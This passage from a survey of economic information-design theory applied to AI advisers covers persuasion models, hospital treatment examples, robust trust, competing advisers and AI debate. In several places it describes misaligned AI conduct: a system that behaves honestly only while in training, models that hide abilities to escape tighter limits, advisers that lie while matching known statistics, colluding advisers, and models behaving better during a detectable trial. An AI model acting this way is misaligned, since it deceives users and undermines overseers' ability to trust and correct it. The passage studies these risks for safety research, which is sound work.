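The agenda also points out that most economic models take the sender's payoffs as given, whereas training can change an AI system's objective in response to its behavior. A system that knows it is in training may want to avoid being changed, so it might report honestly whenever a report could affect its training and less honestly at other times. An evaluator who judged it by its record in training would then overestimate its honesty.

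UK AISI lists several open problems in information design:

- How does a strategic AI system's choice of what to reveal affect debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, and under what assumptions does debate fail?
- How does the answer change if the system knows it is in training?
- How can people safely use a model that they know is misaligned, meaning that its objective differs from theirs?
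- If a receiver knows that a system is trying to deceive her, can she get more information out of it, perhaps by limiting the form of its messages?
- What should people reward when reporting a probability changes that probability, as when a forecast of a bank failure starts a run?

The prosecutor example shows that limiting the form of messages can help the person who receives them. If the law allowed the prosecutor only a fully revealing investigation or none, he would choose the fully revealing one, because it would bring 30 convictions and no investigation would bring none. The judge would then always reach the right verdict. Such a limit is harder to impose on a model that writes free text, and it is also harder to know which limit would help.

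### When withholding information helps the person

An assistant that wants exactly what the user wants will often reveal errors. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. In one example, logging is off and CUDA has an even chance of installing. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA installed and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, she doesn't run it. The assistant turns logging on so that she can run the experiment only when CUDA has installed, which raises their expected payoff from 0 to 0.5.

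Even a perfectly aligned assistant sometimes has reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues say an assistant interferes with observations if its action gives the person only a garbling of what she would have seen after a different action with otherwise identical effects. They find three incentives to interfere.

Hiding information can help a user when the assistant knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she asks her computer for a list of available CUDA versions and gets six, of which only two work with her other software. The assistant knows which two, but it can only remove items from the list. If she picks at random from the full list, she has a one in three chance of getting a version that works, but if the assistant first removes the four that don't, she is certain to get one.

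If the user knows the assistant's rule for removing items, the shorter list tells her which versions are compatible, which the full list didn't, even though the removal looks like a loss of information on its own. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to remove anything if it can send the user messages freely. In practice, messages take time to read and users may misunderstand them.

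The assistant may also mislead the user to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two ordinary computers, and the assistant will later choose between an ordinary computer and a graphics computer for her. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics computer, it can learn from her choice which kind she prefers. She could convey this without being misled by using a code, such as choosing the first computer if she prefers graphics computers, but people are unlikely to do this. It would be more practical to let her state her preferences. With free communication in both directions, neither the code nor the interference is necessary.

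The third incentive comes from human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. In a common model of human choice, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. The user chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in value and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

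With β = 1, a user who reads the manual chooses wrongly 27 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. A user who reads the summary expects a difference of 4 and chooses wrongly 2 percent of the time, for an average of 3.93. The summary helps her even though the assistant has no information beyond what is in the manual. The gain is small and depends on this model of error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

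One experiment used a simulated shopping game to measure how much an assistant should hide from a user. The assistant knew one attribute of some products, and the user knew another attribute of every product. Hiding a product steered the user away from it, but also wasted what the user knew about it. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the payoff they shared. The more the assistant knew, the more it should hide, up to a point. If the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one.

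Someone who sees only that an assistant removed part of its output can't tell whether the removal hides a failure or helps the user choose. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they withhold information and let users override it.

#### Highlighting a few facts

A person who decides many complicated cases may not have time to read each one in full. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that choose a few facts to show her, such as the most relevant lines of a job application. The algorithm's designer wants the same decision she does. The algorithm can leave facts out but cannot change them, as in verifiable disclosure.

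The best choice depends on whether she considers why the algorithm chose those facts. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being faulty. The algorithm can show her only one part, and it shows a faulty one whenever there is one. If it shows a working part, a sophisticated reader concludes that all ten work. A naive reader learns only about that part and thinks there is a 39 percent chance that the other nine all work.

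Guo and Spiess prove that a policy designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, but the best policy for naive readers can be computed efficiently if the maximum number of facts is fixed. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers. A sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one under the same policy, although she may do much worse than under a policy designed for her.

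A simulation tested the idea with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. A fact that is usually informative can mislead in a particular case. For example, a large garden usually raises a home's price, but mentioning it would worsen a naive reader's estimate if the home is cheap for some other reason.

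The same tool would be less helpful if the designer wanted a different decision. Every fact on the screen would still be true, but the designer could choose facts that favored its aim. Guo and Spiess compare this to Bayesian persuasion because the deception would come mainly from leaving out the most relevant facts.

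## A single AI adviser whose goals may differ from the user's

A hospital that asks an AI which patients to treat may not know whether the AI shares its aims. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much such an AI could help or harm if the hospital can check the AI's claims only against existing data.

In their example, 40 of every 100 patients need a risky treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each who doesn't, and gets 0 for anyone it leaves untreated. Treating all 100 would lose 20, so without advice the hospital treats nobody.

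The hospital now gives the AI one more attribute, such as the result of a genetic test, which 40 of the patients have and 60 lack. Only the AI knows how this attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the hospital treats a group if the reported share is at least half. Suppose the 40 patients with the attribute are exactly the 40 who need treatment.

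| | Reported need, 40 patients with the attribute | Reported need, 60 patients without it | Whom the hospital treats | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 100% | 0% | The right 40 | 0.4 |
| False report | 0% | 67% | The wrong 60 | −0.6 |
| Hospital ignores the AI | – | – | Nobody | 0 |

The false report passes the hospital's check because two thirds of 60 is 40, the number of patients known to need treatment. The reported probabilities average to the prior, so they are Bayes plausible, but they are assigned to the wrong patients. Employers face the same difficulty in Lin and Liu's model of credible persuasion, where they can check only how often a school gives each grade.

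The goal of Fudenberg and Liang's misaligned AI is to hurt the hospital, but a more ordinary bias could have the same effect here. An AI rewarded for each treatment would also choose the false report, because that report leads to 60 treatments instead of 40.

The best case requires an honest AI and an attribute that happens to be related to the need for treatment. If the two were unrelated, an honest AI would report that, and the hospital would be no better off than before.

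### Limiting whom the AI can single out

The hospital can't change the AI's aims, but it can choose which attributes the AI sees. Suppose it shows the AI an attribute that only 10 of the 100 patients have. At best, all 10 need treatment and the AI recommends it, for an average payoff of 0.1. At worst, none of them need treatment and the AI recommends it for all 10, for an average payoff of −0.1. The AI can't get the other 90 treated, because at least 45 of them would have to need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 40 patients do.

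This protection disappears once the attribute singles out 20 patients. The AI can then claim that the other 80 include all 40 who need treatment, which is just enough for the hospital to treat them.

| Patients the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Just under 20 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 30 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 40 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

(A formula in the paper's example would make the worst case −0.7 when the attribute singles out 30 patients. But only 60 patients don't need treatment, so if the hospital treats the other 70, at least 10 of them benefit.)

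Fudenberg and Liang call a pair of best and worst cases efficient if the hospital can't improve one without making the other worse. The efficient pairs form a frontier, which in this example is two straight lines. Between ignoring the AI and letting it single out just under 20 patients, each unit added to the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. From there to 40 patients, each unit added lowers it by two. Singling out 30 patients isn't efficient, because the hospital could toss a coin to choose between singling out just under 20 and singling out 40. Its best case would still average 0.3, and its worst case −0.4 instead of −0.5.

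The hospital's choice depends on how much weight it gives the worst case. If the weight is above one half, the hospital should ignore the AI. If the weight is between one third and one half, the hospital should let the AI single out just under 20 patients, and if it is below one third, 40. One can read the weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned, but both cases also assume a very informative attribute.

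The advice is simpler when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. An attribute that singles out 10 percent of patients can then lead the hospital to mistreat at most 10 percent, because the AI can never convince it to treat everyone else. A hospital willing to risk mistreating up to 10 percent of its patients should let the AI single out one group of 10 percent, or several rarer groups that add up to 10 percent. It should use its existing data to decide whether to treat the remaining patients.

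#### Fixing the number of treatments

In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the hospital also decide in advance how many patients to treat, so the AI chooses only which ones. If the hospital treats 40 of the 100 patients, the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, because the AI can no longer get 60 patients treated, though it can still pick the wrong 40.

Even with this safeguard, the AI isn't worth using for a hospital that cares more about the worst case than the best. If the AI's inputs could reveal anything, each unit of possible gain still comes with a unit of possible loss, however many patients the hospital treats. To get a better trade-off, the hospital has to restrict what the inputs can reveal.

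Suppose 8 of every 18 patients need treatment, and the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted inputs and 8 treatments, the hospital gains 8 at best and loses 8 at worst, so it would rather ignore the AI. Now suppose it treats 3 patients and uses only inputs that can't identify any group in which fewer than a third of patients need treatment. At best, all 3 need the treatment, for a gain of 3. At worst, only one does, for a net loss of 1. The weighted average is 3/8 × 3 − 5/8 × 1 = 0.5, so the hospital benefits from using the AI.

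The restriction allows the inputs to prove that a patient needs treatment, but not that she doesn't, because a misaligned AI would use that proof to choose whom to treat. If most patients need treatment, the hospital would treat everyone by default, and the restriction should be reversed.

The revised paper also shows which patients a cautious hospital should leave to the AI. Suppose the treatment helps 44 percent of young patients, 70 percent of the middle-aged and 10 percent of the old. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it should stop using the AI first for the old, then for the middle-aged and last for the young, whose success rate is closest to one half. A restriction on inputs can never guarantee a higher success rate among the treated than in the group as a whole, so for old patients it can't rule out a worst case in which 90 percent of treatments fail.

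The difficulty is that the hospital must know the maximum an unfamiliar input could reveal without knowing how that input relates to the need for treatment. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how it would find that maximum.

### Deciding how far to follow the advice

A user who can't restrict the AI's inputs can still restrict how she responds to its messages. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study a user who knows the probability that her adviser is honest and assumes that a dishonest one will send whatever messages hurt her most. They look for the response that gives her the highest guaranteed payoff.

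Suppose an AI knows exactly which 40 of 100 patients need treatment. Following its advice gains 40 if it is honest and loses 60 if it names the wrong patients. The hospital should follow the advice only if the AI is more than 60 percent likely to be honest. Dworczak and Smolin show that when the user has no information of her own and only two possible actions, the best response is almost always to follow the advice fully or ignore it, as in this example.

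When the user can adjust her action more finely, she does best to take moderate advice at face value and discount extreme advice. Dworczak and Smolin call the set of reports she takes at face value the "trust region". If a report falls outside this region, she acts as if the AI had sent a particular report on its edge.

For example, suppose a user is estimating the probability that a statement is true, and her loss is the squared error. The AI is honest with probability 5/6, and an honest AI's report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Her trust region then runs from 30 to 70 percent, so she accepts a report of 55 percent but treats a report of 95 percent as 70 percent.

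The limit is 70 percent because a misaligned AI sends some of the high reports. On average, 10 of every 12 reports are honest, and 3 of those are above 70 percent, with an average of 85. The other 2 come from a misaligned AI, which does the most damage by sending an extreme report in the wrong direction. One of those 2 is therefore a high report about a statement that the AI privately considers unlikely, giving it a probability of 25 percent on average. The average probability of the statements in all 4 high reports is (3 × 85 + 25)/4 = 70 percent.

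The region in this example shrinks as the AI becomes less likely to be honest, and it contains only the prior when the probability of honesty is one half. With two possible states, no user can guarantee herself any benefit from an adviser whose probability of honesty is below one half. With more states, the threshold can be much lower. If exactly one of ten drugs works and each is equally likely to be the one, a patient who picks at random succeeds 10 percent of the time, but following an adviser who is honest 20 percent of the time raises her chance of success to at least 20 percent.

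Testing an AI before using it may not settle how much freedom to give it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model AI systems that can conceal abilities but not fake them. Tests work fully in this model if more capable systems are less biased, but add nothing if more capable systems are more biased, because those systems would underperform to escape tighter limits. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a person should trust an AI with every kind of decision only if its values almost perfectly match hers, though she may reasonably delegate a particular kind of decision to a misaligned AI that is accurate enough.

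### An AI that selects but doesn't lie

Yachbes and Tardos return to the standard model of Bayesian persuasion, with the AI as the sender and the user as the receiver. The state is a string of n bits. The user guesses every bit and gets 1 point for each correct guess. The AI gets 1 point for each bit she guesses is 1, whether or not she is right. For example, each bit might record whether a product suits her, and the AI might earn a commission on everything she buys.

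Yachbes and Tardos ask how much the user can gain if the AI uses a structure that is best for itself. Let R be the average number of bits she guesses correctly, S the average number she guesses to be 1, and P the average number that really are 1. If she guesses 1, she adds 1 to S, and she also adds 1 to R if the bit is 1. If she correctly guesses 0, she adds 1 to R only. In each of these cases, the total is one plus the true bit. If she wrongly guesses 0, the total is zero, which is lower. Adding up over all the bits gives

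R + S ≤ n + P.

Next, let M be the most the AI could get if it could persuade her about each bit separately. Each bit would then be a small version of the prosecutor's problem. If a bit is 1 with probability p, the AI could get her to guess 1 with probability 2p, or with certainty if p is at least one half. With no message at all, she would guess the likelier value of each bit and get R₀ of them right on average. One can check bit by bit that

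R₀ = n + P − M.

For a bit with p = 0.3, for instance, this is 0.7 = 1 + 0.3 − 0.6. Combining the two lines gives R − R₀ ≤ M − S, so the user gains at most the amount by which the AI falls short of M.

#### Pairing the true state with a random one

To limit that shortfall, Yachbes and Tardos describe a simple scheme the AI can always use. It draws a second state at random from the prior and shows the user both states without saying which is the true one. She considers them equally likely. If either state has a 1 in some position, that bit is at least 50 percent likely to be 1, so she is willing to guess 1 there.

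She guesses 1 for a given bit unless that bit is 0 in both states, which happens with probability (1 − p)². With p = 0.3, she guesses 1 with probability 0.51, compared with a maximum of 0.6. If the AI revealed everything, the share of her guesses that are 1 would be p. For every p, the scheme achieves at least half of the possible increase from p to the maximum. The AI's best structure does at least as well, so its shortfall is at most (M − P)/2.

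M − P turns out to equal n − R₀, the average number of mistakes the user would make with no message. The AI's best structure can therefore remove at most half of her mistakes:

R ≤ R₀ + (n − R₀)/2.

She gets at least half of the bits right without help, so her score with the AI is at most 3/2 of her score without it. For example, if there are 100 bits and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, she gets 50 right alone and at most 75 with the AI.

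#### When the user gains something

If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing. The AI can treat each bit as a separate prosecutor's problem and get the full M, which leaves no shortfall for her to benefit from. She gains little if the bits are close to independent. For example, if every string has at least 90 percent of the probability it would have under independence, her gain is at most a tenth of n.

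Correlation between the bits can help the user because one message has to cover all of them, as in public persuasion. A message that makes one bit look more likely to be 1 may make another look less likely. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which the AI's best structure always leaves her with two equally likely strings.

| Strings she considers possible | How often | Her guesses | Bits guessed to be 1 | Average number correct |
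|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100101 or 100110 | 20% | 100111 | 4 | 5 |
| 001000 or 010111 | 40% | 011111 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100011 or 111000 | 20% | 111011 | 5 | 4 |
| 010111 or 111000 | 20% | 111111 | 6 | 3.5 |

On average, she guesses 5 bits to be 1, and Yachbes and Tardos use prices, as in the dual of the prosecutor's problem, to prove that the AI can't do better. If the six bits were independent, with the same individual probabilities, the AI could raise this to 5.8. In this example, she gains all of the 0.8 that the AI loses. She gets 3.9 bits right instead of 3.1, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible ratio for any number of bits therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is unknown.

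### What protects the user from harm

The 3/2 bound limits how much the user can gain but doesn't guarantee her any benefit. She won't score below R₀, because she can ignore the message. This holds only if she knows the AI's information structure and updates correctly.

Suppose there are 100 independent bits, each with a 30 percent chance of being 1, and exactly 30 of them are. As with the prosecutor's 100 defendants, the AI's best structure leads the user to guess 1 for 60 bits. She gets 70 right, the same number she would get with no message. If the AI secretly switched to recommending 1 for every bit and she still trusted it, she would get only 30 right.

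She might become suspicious if she saw 100 recommendations to guess 1 when she expected 60. But an AI that wanted to hurt her could make exactly 60 such recommendations, all for bits that are really 0, and she would get only 10 right. This is the same kind of lie as in Fudenberg and Liang's treatment problem, where the AI gives the correct total but picks the wrong cases.

In Yachbes and Tardos's model, the AI selects what to tell the user but follows a rule she knows, so at worst she learns nothing useful. In Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 model, the AI may lie in any way that fits the known statistics, so asking it can be worse than not asking, and the hospital has to limit the AI's influence beforehand. People who use AI systems today are usually closer to the hospital's position, because they can't see the rule behind the advice they get.

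However, the hospital's worst case is very pessimistic. It requires an AI that knows everything about the patients and an attribute that happens to identify exactly who needs treatment. It also assumes that the hospital can't learn from results as it treats patients. If the false report were true, two in three of the patients the hospital treated would benefit, and the chance that none of the first ten did would be about 1 in 59,000. A hospital that saw ten failures in a row would stop long before it had treated all 60 patients. It would not get this warning in time if the treatment took years to show its effects, or if it had to treat everyone at once.

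## Several AI advisers with different biases

A hospital that gets advice from a single AI can protect itself only by limiting the AI's inputs or discounting its advice. If it consults several AIs with different aims, one may reveal what another would hide. Economists first worked out when this happens for human senders, such as opposing lawyers.

In the original trial, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's best investigation leads to 60 convictions, half of them wrongful. If a defense attorney who wants acquittals joins the trial, she can order a test that proves guilt for one of the 30 guilty defendants and is inconclusive for everyone else. Of the 60 people the prosecutor incriminated, 59 then have an inconclusive result. Only 29 of those 59 are guilty, which is less than half, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor gets one conviction, whereas an honest investigation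 would have guaranteed him 30.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium of this trial. In equilibrium, neither attorney can gain by adding information at any belief the judge might reach, so each attorney's payoff curve must touch its concave closure at every such belief. The prosecutor's curve touches its closure at 0 and from one half upward, and the defense attorney's touches its closure below one half and at 1. The two conditions hold together only at 0 and 1, the beliefs at which the judge is certain.

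Attorneys who share an interest in secrecy may reveal less. In another example, a judge will convict a confessed terrorist only if the CIA probably obtained the confession legally. Both attorneys also want to keep terrorist groups from learning the CIA's methods. If the judge again starts out 30 percent sure that the confession was legal, and the attorneys' concern for secrecy is strong enough, then in one equilibrium the judge ends up either 25 or 75 percent sure.

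These results let each sender run any test, including one whose errors coincide with those of the other side's test. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders with exactly opposed aims who run independent tests, such as two lobbyists who commission separate reports. Each sender can guarantee itself the payoff from full revelation by revealing everything. Since one's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. If one side left the receiver in doubt, the other could usually find evidence strong enough to exploit that doubt.

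For almost all payoffs, the receiver then learns enough to choose her best action, though she may not learn the state. For example, a politician who would pass the same climate law for a medium or a high threat may never find out which of the two she faces. The result can fail if the senders have very few tests to choose from. Ravindran and Cui suggest that someone who can add one more expert should pick the one who disagrees most with the others.

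### When competition reveals less than collusion

Most competitors are not exact opponents. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives the condition under which competing senders are sure not to reveal less than they would if they colluded to maximize their total payoff. The condition is that, whatever the others do, each sender can alone bring about any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. If the colluding senders would reveal more than some equilibrium does, at least one of them must prefer the collusive outcome. Under the condition, that sender could produce it alone, which contradicts the assumption that the senders were in equilibrium.

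Two drug firms that can each test only their own drug do not meet this condition. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given consumer. Of 100 consumers, half always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more than 50 percent likely to work well. The table lists firm 1's expected sales first and firm 2's second.

| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals how well its drug works |
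|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reveals nothing | 25, 25 | 40, 20 |
| Firm 1 reveals how well its drug works | 20, 40 | 34, 34 |

Each firm sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the firms colluded, they would both reveal their results and sell 68 instead of 50. If each could also test the other's drug, each would want to publish its rival's results, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

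The condition also fails if two firms each hold one of two facts and both would rather have neither fact published than only one. Each may then stay silent because the other does. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that a receiver can also be worse off with more senders when disclosing verifiable information is costly.

Even when the condition holds, competing senders might reveal a different fact than they would if they worked together, and that fact could be less useful to the receiver.

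### Advisers whose biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI advisers. In the paper's model, a user talks to several AIs, none of which shares her aims. The paper shows that she can do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI if her payoff is close to a weighted average of the advisers' payoffs.

Formally, let u(a, ω) be the user's payoff from action a in state ω, and Uᵢ(a, ω) the payoff of adviser i. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that

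|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε

for every action and state, where the sum runs over the advisers and ε is a small error. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

The motivating example is a doctor who consults medical AIs, each of which favors one company's drugs. Suppose 60 of 100 patients need drug A and 40 need drug B. The doctor wants to prescribe the right drug as often as possible. Each drug's maker has an AI model, which gets 1 point for every patient who receives the right drug and 2 more for every patient who receives its maker's drug.

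If the doctor had only A's model, it would give her no information, and she would prescribe A to everyone. If she had only B's model, it would use the prosecutor's strategy and recommend B for the 40 patients who need it and 40 who don't.

| What the doctor learns | Right prescriptions | A's model | B's model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 260 | 60 | 160 |
| B's slanted recommendations | 60 | 100 | 220 | 160 |
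| Which drug each patient needs | 100 | 220 | 180 | 200 |

Exactly one model gets the 2-point bonus for each patient, so the average of the two payoffs is always the number of right prescriptions plus 100. The condition therefore holds exactly, with equal weights.

Now suppose both models advise the doctor. Either could tell her which drug each patient needs, and A's model would then get 220 points and B's model 180. In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its rule, so A's model must get at least 220 and B's at least 180. Their average is therefore at least 200, so all 100 patients get the right drug.

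With an error of ε, the same argument guarantees the user at least the payoff from a perfectly aligned adviser minus 2ε. She loses up to ε in going from her own payoff under full revelation to the advisers' average, and up to ε more in going from their average back to her own payoff in equilibrium. The argument requires that she would act the same way whichever adviser revealed everything, which is true if each adviser alone can tell her enough to identify her best action.

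Biases might also cancel out if developers all try to match the user's values but miss in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models this takes if the errors are independent. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ten actions and ten states, 415 models are enough to make it 95 percent likely that the simple average of their payoffs is within 0.1 of the user's for every action and state. Fewer models might be enough with better-chosen weights, but 415 is far more than the number of companies that develop leading models.

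### Users who make mistakes, or who choose one adviser

A user who can only estimate her payoffs may act differently depending on which adviser informs her, because a tiny change in her estimates can change which action looks best. To address this, Collina and colleagues consider a user who honestly reports her current estimates in each round of conversation. She then makes random mistakes according to the same formula as the user who chose between two settings with a manual or a summary, so small changes in her estimates have only a small effect on her choices. With two actions and the formula's β set to 10, these mistakes reduce her expected payoff by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

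The guarantee also requires that her information and the advisers' overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. It can fail if a doctor and the AI each know a different fact and the two facts matter only in combination. The proven bound is very loose. With two actions, it takes about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee estimates within 0.1 of the truth 90 percent of the time. Real conversations may converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show this.

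More practically, the user might try all the advisers and then use only the one that serves her best. In the drug example, suppose A's model starts by revealing nothing, so the doctor gets 60 prescriptions right. She will switch to B's model if its rule gets 61 right, and that rule can still steer 79 patients to B. A's model can then get her back with a rule that gets 62 right and puts 98 patients on A. Each side gains by being more accurate than the other until the doctor gets all 100 right.

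Collina and colleagues prove that the user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, with no assumption about how her information relates to the advisers'. If she got less, at least one adviser would gain by offering her the best possible rule, and she would switch to it. The advisers get no direct benefit from being chosen, but they compete for her because the chosen adviser influences what she does.

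### What the experiments tested

Most of Collina and colleagues' experiments test whether a weighted average of models can match a person better than any single model does. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that described an ordinary person, and these ratings stood in for the user's values. Another model rephrased the prompt 100 times to create 100 advisers. The best weighted average's squared error was about 52 percent lower than the best single adviser's.

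They did the same with film ratings, using the average ratings of real people as the target. The weighted average reduced the error by about 71 percent, while a simple average did worse than the best single adviser. In a third test, they compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of individual Americans. Nonnegatively weighted combinations of models consistently matched people better than the best single model, and adding more models generally improved the match.

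These results suggest that a mixture of advisers can be closer to a person than any single adviser is. However, the theorem requires the weighted average to be close for every action and state, while the experiments measured average error. They also measured what models say they prefer, which may differ from what their training leads them to pursue. In the moral test, the same model produced both the user's ratings and the advisers', so the test couldn't detect a bias that this model has and people don't.

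Collina and colleagues also simulated advisers competing to be chosen by the user. The simulations used tables of payoffs for up to six advisers rather than language models. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical guarantee, even in the worst equilibrium, and was often well above it. Adding a second adviser usually helped her considerably.

One of the tables shows how the weighted average can fail when the advisers share a bias. The user is an average film viewer, and each adviser has the tastes of one genre's fans. The average viewer rates *Star Wars* above *The Matrix*. Five of the six groups of fans prefer *The Matrix*, and the sixth rates the films equally, so no weighting of the six puts *Star Wars* first. The error matters little here, since the average viewer's ratings of the two films differ by only 0.01.

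### Where the argument can fail

Shared biases can do much more damage in other cases. In the earlier hospital example, 40 of 100 patients need a risky treatment. If the hospital consults two AIs that each earn a fee for every treatment, they can both recommend the same 80 patients, including all 40 who need it. The hospital follows the advice but gains nothing from it, and neither AI would earn more by revealing more information. Adding a third AI with the same bias does not change this outcome.

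Suppose every adviser had the hospital's preferences plus a bonus of 0.1 per treatment. The theorem would then limit the hospital's loss to 0.1 per patient. The danger therefore depends on the bias that all the advisers share, even if their individual biases are large. Models trained on similar text and similar human feedback may well have similar biases.

Collusion is a separate problem, because an equilibrium only rules out gains that one adviser can make alone. Suppose A's model gets a bonus of 4 when the doctor prescribes A, and B's model gets a bonus of 1 when the doctor prescribes B. Weights of 1/5 and 4/5 still make the biases cancel, so competition gets every patient the right drug. But when a patient who needs B gets A instead, the two models' combined payoff is 4, compared with 3 if she gets B. If A's maker could pay B's maker to have its model reveal nothing, the doctor would prescribe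 A to everyone and be wrong 40 times in 100.

UK AISI points out that AI systems may coordinate in unexpected ways, which would make collusion harder to detect. It also lists as an open problem how to define "independent" when a safety method relies on independent models.

The guarantee for a user who consults all the advisers also assumes that each of them could tell her everything she needs to know. If each drug maker's model had data only on its own drug, none could do this. Each might then do best by revealing nothing, like the two companies that tested only their own drugs.

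Even if each model's fixed weights commit it to a rule, the user also has to learn the rule each one follows. A trial period makes this easier because she only needs to compare how well she does with each adviser. But she still has to find out which decisions were right, and a model that detects the trial could behave better during it than afterward.

Finally, the advisers have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give an example in which two of every three defendants are guilty, so a judge with no information convicts everyone. A prosecutor who ignores the defense attorney has no reason to reveal anything. A defense attorney who ignores the prosecutor reveals just enough to get all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge sees both attorneys' evidence but is right only two times in three, the same as with no information. Asking several AIs is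 therefore not enough if each developer designs its model as though it were the user's only adviser.

Even advisers that look for their best response may struggle to find it. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, prove that computing one adviser's best response to the others is NP-hard and that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. A fast method for finding an equilibrium here would also find equilibria in a very wide class of games. They instead use a neural network to look for local equilibria, in which no adviser gains from a small change. Some of these are better than full revelation for at least one party and worse for none. But Collina and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover local equilibria, because revealing everything may require a large change.

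### Comparison with AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models take turns arguing about a claim, and a human judge picks the winner. Each model aims only to win, so their aims are exactly opposed. The hope is that honest arguments will win because lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate resembles the trial with two attorneys, except that a debater can say anything, while the attorneys can't fake a test result and the judge knows each test's error rates. Whether the honest debater wins depends on whether they can find the false step in the other's argument and whether the judge can recognize it. Collina and colleagues cite later work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and others on which questions an honest debater can win with limited computing power when the judge can consult people only a limited number of times.

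A developer who sets up a debate chooses the debaters' goals, so doesn't need the biases of the models on the market to cancel out. However, two copies of the same model may share a false belief that neither would challenge. Collina and colleagues' approach can handle choices with many options and advisers whose aims partly agree, but it relies on the market to supply the right mix of biases.

For both methods, the theory is most reassuring when the advisers have the same facts and opposed biases, and the user can interpret what they tell her. The human senders in Wu and Ye's experiment fell short of what the theory predicts, even though their aims were opposed. Researchers could test AI advisers directly by giving several language models the same facts and different known biases, then measuring whether people decide better with all of them than with the best one alone.
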